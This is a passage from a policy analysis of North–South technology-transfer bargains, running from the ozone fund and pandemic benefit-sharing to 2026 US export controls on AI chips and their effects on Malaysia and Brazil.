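Recipients also had complaints. Governments had promised to transfer substitutes "under fair and most favourable conditions", but private companies owned the patents. Indian firms that wanted to make the main new refrigerant, HFC-134a, found the owners' terms prohibitive. The fund was better at helping factories use the new chemicals than make them. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, a breach they later traced largely to eastern China. They could detect it without the cooperation of whoever was responsible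 because they could measure the gas in the air. Emissions fell after China tightened enforcement.

### Indonesia's virus samples

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a network of laboratories that track influenza. National laboratories sent samples free of charge to a few reference laboratories, mostly in rich countries, which studied them and passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. The companies sold the vaccines at prices that the countries supplying the samples often could not afford.

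Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu around the end of 2006, after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over the viruses, relying partly on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states rights over their genetic resources. At the time about eight in ten Indonesians with confirmed H5N1 infections died. If a strain began to spread easily between people, making a matching vaccine would require samples of that strain.

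Indonesia's leverage was unusually strong because one branch of H5N1 circulated only there. Critics including the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke said that Indonesia was endangering the whole world, including its own people. The charge was fair, but the old arrangement had left Indonesians with little prospect of a vaccine. When a different influenza, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had ordered most of the vaccine in advance, and WHO's donated doses mostly reached poor countries after the worst had passed.

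### What companies owe under the 2011 framework

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It does not bind governments, but a company that wants samples from the network must sign a binding contract with WHO. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO to buy at an affordable price. Two similar options cover antiviral drugs. The last two are licences for manufacturers in developing countries, one on fair terms and the other royalty-free.

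The promise of a share in "real time" addresses the problem of 2009, because WHO does not have to wait until richer customers have received their orders. If a company makes 50 million doses a month and donates 10 per cent, WHO receives 5 million doses every month from the start.

Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution. WHO set the total at $28 million a year, about half the network's running costs, and most of it goes to laboratories and preparedness in developing countries. These contributions have delivered benefits, while the vaccine promises remain untested because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009. No company had to choose a licence, so the framework is much more likely to give the South doses than the ability to make them.

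The framework covers physical samples but not genetic sequences, the written record of a virus's genes. That became a serious gap as laboratories learned to make vaccines from sequences alone. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine without a sample, two days after Chinese scientists published the sequence.

### The missing pandemic annex

The 2011 framework also covers only influenza, so it did nothing to secure Covid vaccines for poorer countries. WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. According to Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), a Geneva Graduate Institute publication, technology transfer was the last point in dispute. In the agreement's text (WHO, 2025), members promise transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". The North thus got the voluntary rule it had fought for, without success, at UNCTAD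 40 years earlier.

The South did better on supplies. Participating manufacturers are to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. They would allocate half of that to WHO and supply the other half at affordable prices, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. If they made 4 billion doses in the first year, WHO could get 800 million.

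None of this applies yet, because governments cannot sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and 60 must then ratify the agreement. They missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and extended it by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals, one from the African countries and one from the European Union. Both would use laboratories coordinated by WHO and give each sample a permanent identifier so that it could be traced.

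The African and European proposals differ over who holds the data and when a company's obligations begin. In the African proposal, countries or regions keep the samples and sequences, and a manufacturer must accept an access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract before it sees them. The European proposal would connect existing databases and offer several kinds of access. European negotiators fear that heavy obligations at the research stage would slow work on vaccines and push companies to get sequences elsewhere. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts. Most were African countries or members of the Group for Equity, a cross-regional alliance that includes China, India and Brazil.

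The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls this a "transactional approach" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, answered that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to. Zampetti has also warned that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

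It is unclear whether the South still holds anything scarce. Love (2026), who works for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding samples gives unreliable leverage because companies can often find the same pathogen elsewhere, and that proving which sequence a company used may be impractical. Moderna's experience supports the point about leverage. Love would instead attach the obligations to the approval and sale of the finished vaccine. This would work better for a large market such as the EU, which can set conditions for a vaccine maker, than for Malawi, which would mainly harm its own people by refusing to approve a vaccine.

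Pakistan gave a different reply when talks resumed in November (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). It argued that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as getting timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they will get in return. On this view, Southern countries still have leverage because they can delay sharing. Early access may matter a great deal in the first weeks of an outbreak, but that leverage disappears once anyone publishes the sequence.

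The United States, the largest pharmaceutical market, is outside the talks. It left WHO in January 2026, and in October it, Israel and Argentina cast the only three votes against a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness, according to IBTimes UK's *'They Are Going To Kill Us'* (2026). American companies could still sign contracts with WHO, as vaccine makers do under the influenza framework, but their government would not be obliged to let the doses leave the country.

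Negotiators ended their September round without settling which pathogens the annex would cover. Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, that the draft left open whether to exclude influenza, which the 2011 framework already governs. On 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported that governments had again promised to finish by May 2027.

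| Test | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol with its fund | Influenza framework | Pandemic annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concluded? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with binding contracts for companies | Not yet |
| Technology holders joined and stayed? | Yes, though France and China joined only in 1992 | Yes | Mostly: manufacturers signed, but the United States left WHO in 2026 | No: the United States is outside the talks |
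| Measurable access for the South? | Little that non-members did not also get | Yes: money and converted factories | Partly: laboratory funding, with vaccine shares still untested | No |
| Lasted ten years? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

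## Which bargains succeeded, and why

The North–South disputes from the 1960s to the pandemic annex produced 21 agreements, drafts, claims and national policies. In the table below, a full success passes all four tests. A partial success took effect and either kept the technology holders participating or gave the South measurable access, but fell short on another test. A failure never took effect, or took effect without doing either.

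| Case | Concluded? | Technology holders joined and stayed? | Measurable access? | Lasted ten years? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol with its fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full success |
| INTELSAT | Yes | Yes, until 2001 | Yes | Yes | Full success |
| Information Technology Agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes, for buyers | Yes | Full success |
| 1986 imaging principles | Yes, non-binding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full success |
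| Influenza framework | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partial |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | Partial |
| TRIPS | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Partial |
| 1988 allotment plan | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | Yes | Partial |
| Internet Governance Forum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partial |
| 2016 transfer of internet oversight | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partial |
| UNESCO's communication programme (IPDC) | Yes | No | Yes, small | Yes | Partial |
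| US–India Cray agreement | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partial |
| Dubai treaty | Yes | No | No | Yes | Failure |
| Digital Solidarity Fund | Yes | No | Hardly any | No | Failure |
| UNCTAD technology code | No | No | No | No | Failure |
| UN code on transnational corporations | No | No | No | No | Failure |
| New information order | No | No | No | No | Failure |
| 1982 broadcasting principles | No | No | No | No | Failure |
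| Bogotá Declaration | No | No | No | No | Failure |
| Brazil's market reserve | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not a bargain |
| Pandemic annex | Not yet | No | No | No | Pending |

Of the 19 cases with a result, four succeeded fully, eight succeeded partly and seven failed. This count excludes Brazil's reserve, which needed no other state's agreement, and the pandemic annex, which is unfinished.

### The contested scores

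Three of the four full successes are open to challenge. INTELSAT's members handed its satellites to a private company in 2001, but by then the permanent agreement had been in force for 28 years. The Information Technology Agreement passes the access test because it gave poorer members cheaper computers. India's complaint about its lost manufacturers would count under a stricter test of whether a country could make the technology as well as buy it.

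The 1986 imaging principles have the weakest claim to full success, because the United States had been selling Landsat images to anyone since the 1970s. Their score depends on a 1992 American law that placed a legal duty on private operators. If none of the three cases counted as a full success, the Montreal Protocol would be the only full success among the 19 cases.

Some of the partial successes, such as the 1988 allotment plan, have seen little use. Others, such as TRIPS and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are in constant use but are resented by many Southern governments, which joined partly for reasons other than technology.

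### Six explanations

Southern leverage best explains the influenza framework. Indonesia held virus samples that no other country could supply, and less than five years after it stopped sending them, WHO's members agreed on what manufacturers would owe in return for samples. Rothstein (1988), in *Epitaph for a monument to a failed protest*, observed that developing countries had leverage where every party needed cooperation to reach its own goals. OPEC's oil did not create that kind of need, because a company with a pump design to license, unlike a satellite operator, could do without the South's cooperation. The 1986 imaging principles count against the leverage explanation, because the South obtained access to images with little leverage except its votes.

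The idea that bargains succeed when countries share a danger fits the Montreal Protocol best. But Covid killed people in rich and poor countries, and governments still have not agreed on the annex to the pandemic agreement. The remedy may explain the difference. Every tonne of CFCs that India avoided also protected Americans, but vaccines are scarce early in a pandemic, so a dose for Malawi is one that a rich country cannot use. Shared danger is not necessary for success either, since it played no part in the other three full successes.

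Donors to the Multilateral Fund, which paid for the ozone conversions, knew their bill in advance and could check the cost of each kilogram of CFCs eliminated. By contrast, the UNCTAD code would have affected every licence, and the nuclear treaty promised the "fullest possible exchange". Open-ended promises like these produced little measurable access. The Digital Solidarity Fund also had a limited, calculable cost, since it asked suppliers for only 1 per cent of a contract's price, but it still failed. Few governments or cities saw what they would gain by taking part.

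Voting rules may help explain which bargains succeeded. They are easiest to judge in the UN's work on outer space, where the same countries took up two similar questions in the same decade. In 1982 the majority outvoted the technology holders on satellite television, and the holders ignored the result. In 1986 both sides agreed on the satellite imaging principles without a vote, and operators largely followed them. The comparison is imperfect because the South had also dropped its demand for prior consent by then. INTELSAT fits the explanation best, since its weighted votes protected the large investors for decades. The UNCTAD code counts against it, because the Western states' power to block any text they disliked kept them negotiating until the last night but also let them refuse the final compromise.

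The results of UNESCO's 1980 conference suggest that technical framing can help a bargain last. The conference produced both the resolution on a new information order, which UNESCO abandoned within nine years, and the International Programme for the Development of Communication, which paid for equipment and training and still exists. But technical framing was not enough for UNCTAD's code on technology transfer. By 1985 its negotiators were arguing over individual licence terms, and they still could not agree on who should judge a subsidiary's contracts. Parties may also call a question technical only after they have settled the political part.

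Cold War rivalry may have helped the South at UNESCO. The United States made its 1978 offer of aid while it was trying to defeat a Soviet-sponsored declaration. The rivalry hurt India's request for a Cray supercomputer, because India's ties to Moscow made American officials more cautious.

No single explanation covers all four full successes. In each, the technology holders gained something and could limit what they owed, and the South received things it could use quickly, such as telephone circuits, images, cheaper computers or money to convert factories. The South gained much less where it received a right it lacked the means to use, such as an orbital position. Together, these conditions fit the record better than any of the six explanations alone, but with only four full successes, an analyst could find several other patterns that fit equally well.

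### Krasner on authority and markets

In *Third World vulnerabilities and global negotiations* (1983), the American political scientist Stephen Krasner complained that most Northern analysts assumed developing countries wanted wealth, and neglected "power and control". His book *Structural Conflict* (1985) developed this argument. Most Southern states were weak at home and abroad, so a fall in export prices or a sudden loss of credit could threaten a government's survival. Markets might make such a country richer without protecting it from the next shock.

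Southern governments therefore preferred international rules under which states, rather than markets, decided who got what. In *The Changing Position of the State and State Power in Global Affairs*, a review of the book, Du Plessis (1998) stresses that Krasner thought these governments expected state authority to give them both control and wealth, and did not think they valued control above wealth. Krasner also distinguished relational power, the ability to get a better result under existing rules (as when a ministry bargains down the fee for one licence), from meta-power, the ability to change the rules (as when a bloc rewrites them for all licences).

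The failures in the table support Krasner's account of what the South wanted. In six of the seven, Southern governments were asking for authority over companies, news, broadcasts, orbital positions or networks. The exception was the Digital Solidarity Fund, for which they asked only for money. The imaging principles succeeded after the South gave up its claim to authority over images of its territory. But the Multilateral Fund gave recipients half the seats on its committee, so technology holders were sometimes willing to share authority over a common fund, though not over their own companies.

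A bloc's demands are imperfect evidence of what each government wanted. Rothstein notes that many governments concentrated on bilateral relations and told their delegates to follow the group, which gave a few activist states great influence. Krasner's main evidence was that poor oil importers supported OPEC even though its prices hurt them. Rothstein replies that they also feared further harm, hoped for aid and cheaper oil, and wanted to use OPEC's leverage in other talks. In textiles the positions were reversed, and developing countries sought open markets while the North protected its producers.

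The table gives less support to Krasner's account of when the South succeeded. He named three conditions: institutions open to all states, a relative decline in American power, and a coherent set of ideas. The information order had all three in the late 1970s and still failed, while governments created the ozone fund in 1990, when the United States was emerging from the Cold War as the strongest power. The disagreement arises partly because Krasner counted a change in accepted principles as a success, whereas it does not qualify as one under the four tests.

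Krasner's view that specific rules work better than general principles fits the record well. According to Keohane's *Stephen Krasner* (2010), Krasner also argued that powerful states can destroy international arrangements that go against their interests. Washington did force INTELSAT's privatisation, but UNESCO survived the American withdrawal.

### One forum or many

*Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI* (Schoemaker, 2026) attributes the defeat of the information order partly to the debate running through a single intergovernmental body, UNESCO, which powerful states and media companies could lobby, discredit and finally abandon. A dense set of forums that included companies, engineers and civil society alongside governments would be harder to defeat. Schoemaker offers a UN working group on data governance in Geneva as a model and recommends a separate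 track for citizens in the UN's AI dialogue.

The internet cases partly support this. The Internet Governance Forum has many national and regional offshoots, and DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026) reports that the UN has extended the Summit process to 2035. But these forums did not deliver measurable access, and every state has stayed in the Montreal Protocol's single intergovernmental system. A country that left the protocol would face trade restrictions, whereas the United States lost little by leaving UNESCO. How easily a state can abandon a forum seems to depend more on what it would lose by leaving than on the number of alternatives.

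In *The Empire’s New Clothes*, Benvenisti and Downs argue that powerful states preserve their dominance by promoting fragmentation, the spread of overlapping bodies in international law. Specialised bodies keep weaker states from building coalitions across issues, so a country cannot easily trade its support on one subject for help on another.

Drezner (2007) argues instead, in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, that a single set of rules gives states a common reference point and lets them see who breaks it, whereas several competing sets let a government claim to follow whichever suits it. Any state can choose its forum, but a great power is better able to create a new one or to punish those who stay away.

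The history of technology licensing supports the critics. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised* (2020) recounts how developed states tried to move intellectual property from UNCTAD to the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN's patent and copyright agency, and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. When Southern governments took internet policy to the ITU in 2012, they got a treaty, but the states that owned most of the networks did not join it.

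Drezner examines a contrasting case in which the South succeeded, the WTO's 2001 Doha Declaration on patents and public health, which affirmed that governments could act to make medicines available. The WTO's reputation and the dispute's links to other trade issues temporarily deterred the great powers from moving it to another forum. Such links don't always help weaker countries, since the North had used them to win the TRIPS agreement.

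Having many forums can allow a debate to continue after one state leaves, but it does not make a technology holder keep a promise.

### A base rate for binding transfer demands

One demand recurs throughout these disputes. Southern governments ask that technology holders in general accept a legal duty to help developing countries obtain a technology. Five cases come close enough to count:

- The UNCTAD code, which governments never adopted.
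- Article IV of the nuclear treaty, which produced little access.
- Article 66.2 of TRIPS, which covers only the least developed countries and has no demonstrated effect.
- The Montreal Protocol, which passes all four tests.
- The transfer clause of the Pandemic Agreement, which negotiators made voluntary.

With one success in five bargains, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 2/7, that the next one succeeds. That is about 29 per cent, though the figure depends on how one counts.

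| Way of counting | Successes (*s*) | Cases (*n*) | (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five cases above | 1 | 5 | 29% |
| The same five, with success requiring the ability to make the technology | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| Each of the UNCTAD conference's six sessions as a separate attempt | 1 | 10 | 17% |
| The five cases plus the Law of the Sea | 1 | 6 | 25% |
| All 19 cases with a result in the comparative table | 4 | 19 | 24% |

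The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention required seabed mining companies to sell technology to an international mining enterprise. Governments cancelled that requirement in 1994, before the convention took effect.

The choice of cases can produce a misleading estimate. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a set of teaching notes on forecasting, cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3 per cent chance of winning in 2016 by comparing him with a group defined partly as candidates who "could never be president". The notes recommend using either the simplest possible class or an average over several. The five estimates in the table average about 22 per cent, which is a reasonable starting point.

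*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the rule's estimates depend on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule gives a two-thirds chance of another decade without one if the decade is one trial, but 11/21, or about 52 per cent, if each year is a trial.

Their alternative uses elapsed time. After *S* successes in a fixed period of *T* years, the chance of at least one more in the next *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1). There has been one success in the 62 years since UNCTAD's founding, so the chance that another such bargain starts within ten years is 1 − (72/62)^−2, or about 26 per cent. This figure covers success on any demand, whereas those in the table are for one particular demand.

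Both methods tend to overestimate the chance of success when successes are rare and evidence is thin. Laplace's rule assumes that cases are independent and equally likely to succeed. Before any evidence, it gives every proposal a 50 per cent chance, which is higher than most diplomats would have given the UNCTAD code. Even if the rule's assumptions hold, one success in five is compatible with an underlying rate from about 6 to 58 per cent. The philosopher John D. Norton warns that such formulas produce spurious precision when the facts do not justify exact probabilities.

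The estimate also doesn't account for the terms of a particular proposal. A forecaster should raise it if technology holders need the South's cooperation and can cap their costs, and lower it if the proposal would impose an open-ended duty or give other governments authority over the holders' companies.

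## Access to computing power for AI

To get compute, the chips and data centres that AI models run on, Southern governments ask at the UN for technology transfer and money on behalf of all developing countries. Many also bargain individually with the US government and with the companies that build data centres. The US government has changed its rules on who may buy advanced chips several times since January 2025.

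### Who holds the compute

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. US export law still applies to these chips because designing and making them uses American technology. A Brazilian company may therefore need American permission to buy a chip that has never been in the United States, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

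AI data centres are also concentrated, with a handful of American and Chinese companies controlling over 90 per cent of the world's capacity, according to the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). The two campaign networks gave no source, but their figure matches a 2025 count by University of Oxford researchers, who looked only at data centres that rent out computing power for AI and found them in just 32 countries. American companies such as Meta and xAI also run huge data centres for their own use, so the share is probably similar when those are included.

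A country can host data centres without controlling them. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), but foreign companies own many of the largest sites and choose their customers.

### What the South has asked for

At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China. It asked for permanent support for institutions such as universities and regulators, rather than isolated training courses. It also asked for technology transfer, fair access to data and infrastructure, and "innovative voluntary financing options" (Group of 77, 2026). It did not name a sum or ask for a binding code.

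These demands are milder than those the G77 made at UNCTAD in the 1970s. The group measures success by whether more developing countries gain "knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships", which is close to the test of measurable access. The group's position is also more awkward than in the 1970s, because Chinese companies are now among the technology holders.

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls on governments to mandate technology transfer and set up a Global Fund on AI. The centre is a think tank that developing countries run together.

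The fund was the best-known of the options that UN secretary-general António Guterres put forward in 2025. It would pool voluntary contributions for skills, data and computing power. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion. The South Centre still called the fund "proposed" in July, and neither its statement nor the G77's mentioned a pledge.

If donors met the $3 billion target and spent it all on compute, they could buy 60,000 chips, assuming each cost $50,000 including its share of the servers, network and building. That is about 450 chips for each member of the G77, with nothing left for electricity or staff. Google's project in Malaysia alone is worth $15 billion.

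Campaigners have proposed a "global facility for public compute" that would make a small sum go further. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes a central hub that would coordinate a network of AI research centres for researchers from developing countries. Countries would save money by taking turns on the same chips. If 24 countries each need 1,000 chips for one month a year, they could buy 24,000 chips that sit idle for the other eleven months, or share 2,000 that are in use all year.

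The campaigners want rich countries to carry more of the cost, under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time and money for similar reasons.

### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious users while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. It sorted countries into three groups.

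| Group | Members | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Most other countries | Including Brazil, India, Malaysia and Singapore, but also Poland and Switzerland | A national cap, with higher limits for approved companies |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | More than 20, including China and Iran | Close to a ban |

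No G77 member was among the 18 close partners.

The bureau measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800. The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, and small orders did not count towards it.

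Companies and partner governments protested. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, might be breaking US export law.

### American AI exports and Pax Silica

President Trump replaced the rationing plan with export promotion. In July 2025 he ordered a programme in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete American AI systems, including chips, data centre equipment, models and applications, with help from federal lenders.

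In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Its partners include Japan, South Korea and some G77 members, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

At the group's second summit, on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Helberg advised countries to seek "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs, rather than try to control every layer of the technology within their borders. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed global AI governance by the UN or a new China-backed organisation as a "myth", and said that more than 20 countries supported the American initiative.

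Eleven days later in Geneva, the G77 said that the next divide would concern the capacity to shape technology as well as access to it. Both sides were talking about sovereignty, but Helberg's version lets a country specialise and buy the rest from partners, which would leave it dependent on those partners continuing to sell.

### The licensing rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and added two controls that matter to the South.

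**Licences for five countries.** Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

**Remote access.** Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a third country. The bureau had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access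 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule closes much of that gap. A licence is now required when the parties know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the combined computing power of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between two linked buildings. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick videos on social media, are exempt.

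### One order from two buyers in São Paulo

Suppose a Brazilian cloud firm and an American one each order 1,000 H100s, worth 15.8 million TPP, for data centres in São Paulo.

| What happens | Brazilian firm | American firm |
|---|---|---|
| The seller ships the chips | Needs a licence | No licence if the seller reports the sale |
| The firm rents chips to a Brazilian hospital | No further licence | No licence |
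| The firm rents 500 chips to a Chinese company to train a model (7.9 million TPP) | No further licence | No licence |
| The firm rents 800 chips to that company (12.6 million TPP) | Needs another licence | Needs a licence |
| The firm rents 800 chips to a Chinese shop for product recommendations | No further licence | No licence |

The Brazilian firm's first licence may also restrict whom it serves. The rule treats the two firms alike once they start renting to Chinese customers, and the hospital can get the same computing power from either. But the American firm can order its chips immediately, while the Brazilian one has to wait for a licence that may be refused. A Brazilian bank choosing a supplier would notice this, so the exemption gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in all five countries.

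### Washington's reasons

The bureau's stated reason is diversion, in which a buyer in one country passes chips on to a user the United States has barred. It considers this risk higher than normal in the five countries. It also argues that advanced models could help other states develop weapons, spy and carry out cyberattacks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

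Chip diversion is a problem. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, which US policymakers are scrutinising. Some of those chips may have ended up in China.

The exemption for American companies is easier to defend on security grounds than it first appears, because US courts can reach them directly and they have more to lose. But it also protects their business, and pointing to the risk of diversion does not separate the security benefit from the commercial one. Southern states accused the nuclear suppliers of gatekeeping, and the same charge applies here.

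The case for including Brazil is weaker. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule never explains why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the reason is the port of Pecém, where TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, is building a data centre. But TikTok's main business is recommending videos, which the bureau exempted from its remote-access control. The bureau may worry that ByteDance would train other models at Pecém, but the remote-access control would already cover such training above the threshold, without requiring a licence for every Brazilian buyer.

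Washington has also relaxed some controls on China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for certain chips would be denied with case-by-case review. This fits the November rule if the aim is to choose which chips China gets and on what terms, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that any advanced chip reaching China is an unacceptable danger.

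### How Malaysia and Brazil responded

Malaysia complied at once and then asked for help. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should follow the rule. The government would notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

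On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that officials were struggling to enforce the rule without proper customer records. The bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system, so Malaysia could face penalties for sales it has no way of knowing about.

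The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia may export them only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he said Malaysia would not accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets. Anwar said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

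President Lula's government in Brazil was assessing the rule's impact the day after Washington released it. Brazil is also contesting the separate American trade case over its digital policies, so it may decide how to respond to both together.

### What matches the 1980s and what does not

The closest precedent is India's attempt to buy a Cray supercomputer, which Washington at first wanted Americans to operate. The exemption in the November rule favours a similar arrangement, since the easiest way to bring advanced chips to São Paulo is now for an American company to own and run them. The threat of import restrictions resembles Reagan's threat of tariffs on Brazil, although Brazil was then keeping American computers out and now wants to buy American chips.

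India worked around US restrictions by building the PARAM supercomputer from unrestricted processors. This would be harder to repeat now, because the current rules cover the most powerful processors themselves. Engineers could still link many weaker chips, but training a large model on them would take longer and use more electricity.

**China as a second supplier.** India had almost no possible suppliers besides the United States and Japan, but a government that Washington refuses today can ask Huawei, though it is uncertain how many chips it would get. In June 2025 a senior American official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. Production has probably grown since then, but Chinese companies want far more chips than they can buy. For now, the Chinese alternative may be more useful as a bargaining threat than as a source of chips.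 Anwar's refusal to exclude Chinese investors keeps that threat available.

**Renting remotely.** In the 1980s India had no practical way to run its monsoon forecasts on a computer in Minnesota, but a Brazilian laboratory can now rent chips in Texas, and the November rule does not stop it. The five-country licence therefore reduces Brazil's control over computing more than Brazilians' access to it. Losing that control can still cause harm. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a Russian shareholder, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services only after Nayara went to court.

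**INTELSAT and a shared facility.** A global public compute facility would resemble INTELSAT in letting small states use equipment that none of them could afford alone. It would be easier to run in one respect, because a chip costs about the same to run whether the user is in Lagos or London. The facility would therefore not have to subsidise quiet routes, as INTELSAT did, which exposed it to cheaper rivals. However, AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. Donors would have to keep paying for new ones, and voluntary funds have a poor record of securing repeated contributions.

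The facility's sponsors would also have less leverage than INTELSAT's members had through their ground stations, because a company in Virginia does not need Malawi's permission to sell computing power elsewhere. Countries with spare electricity, land and good cables, such as Malaysia and Brazil, have something the companies want, but most of the least developed countries lack that combination.

### Bilateral deals or a universal right

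Bilateral deals have given countries access to advanced chips faster than any UN process. In November 2025 the United States authorised the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Both countries belong to the G77, but few other members can offer the money, energy and political support that they could. A country without such assets would get little from bargaining alone.

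These deals are also insecure. Washington issued, abandoned and replaced its policy for most of the world within 22 months, and the commerce secretary can extend the licence requirement to another country at any time. The Cray agreement lasted only a few years, which is a reasonable guide to how long the terms of a chip deal will hold.

A universal right of access looks much less likely. The South Centre's call for mandated transfer is a binding demand, and past cases give a starting estimate of about 22 per cent for such demands. The estimate for compute should be lower, because the chip companies can sell everything they make without the South's cooperation and the cost of such a duty would have no obvious limit. The right might also go unused, like most of the orbital positions that governments reserved in 1988. Running 50,000 H100s takes about 70 megawatts around the clock, more than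 the smallest national grids can supply.

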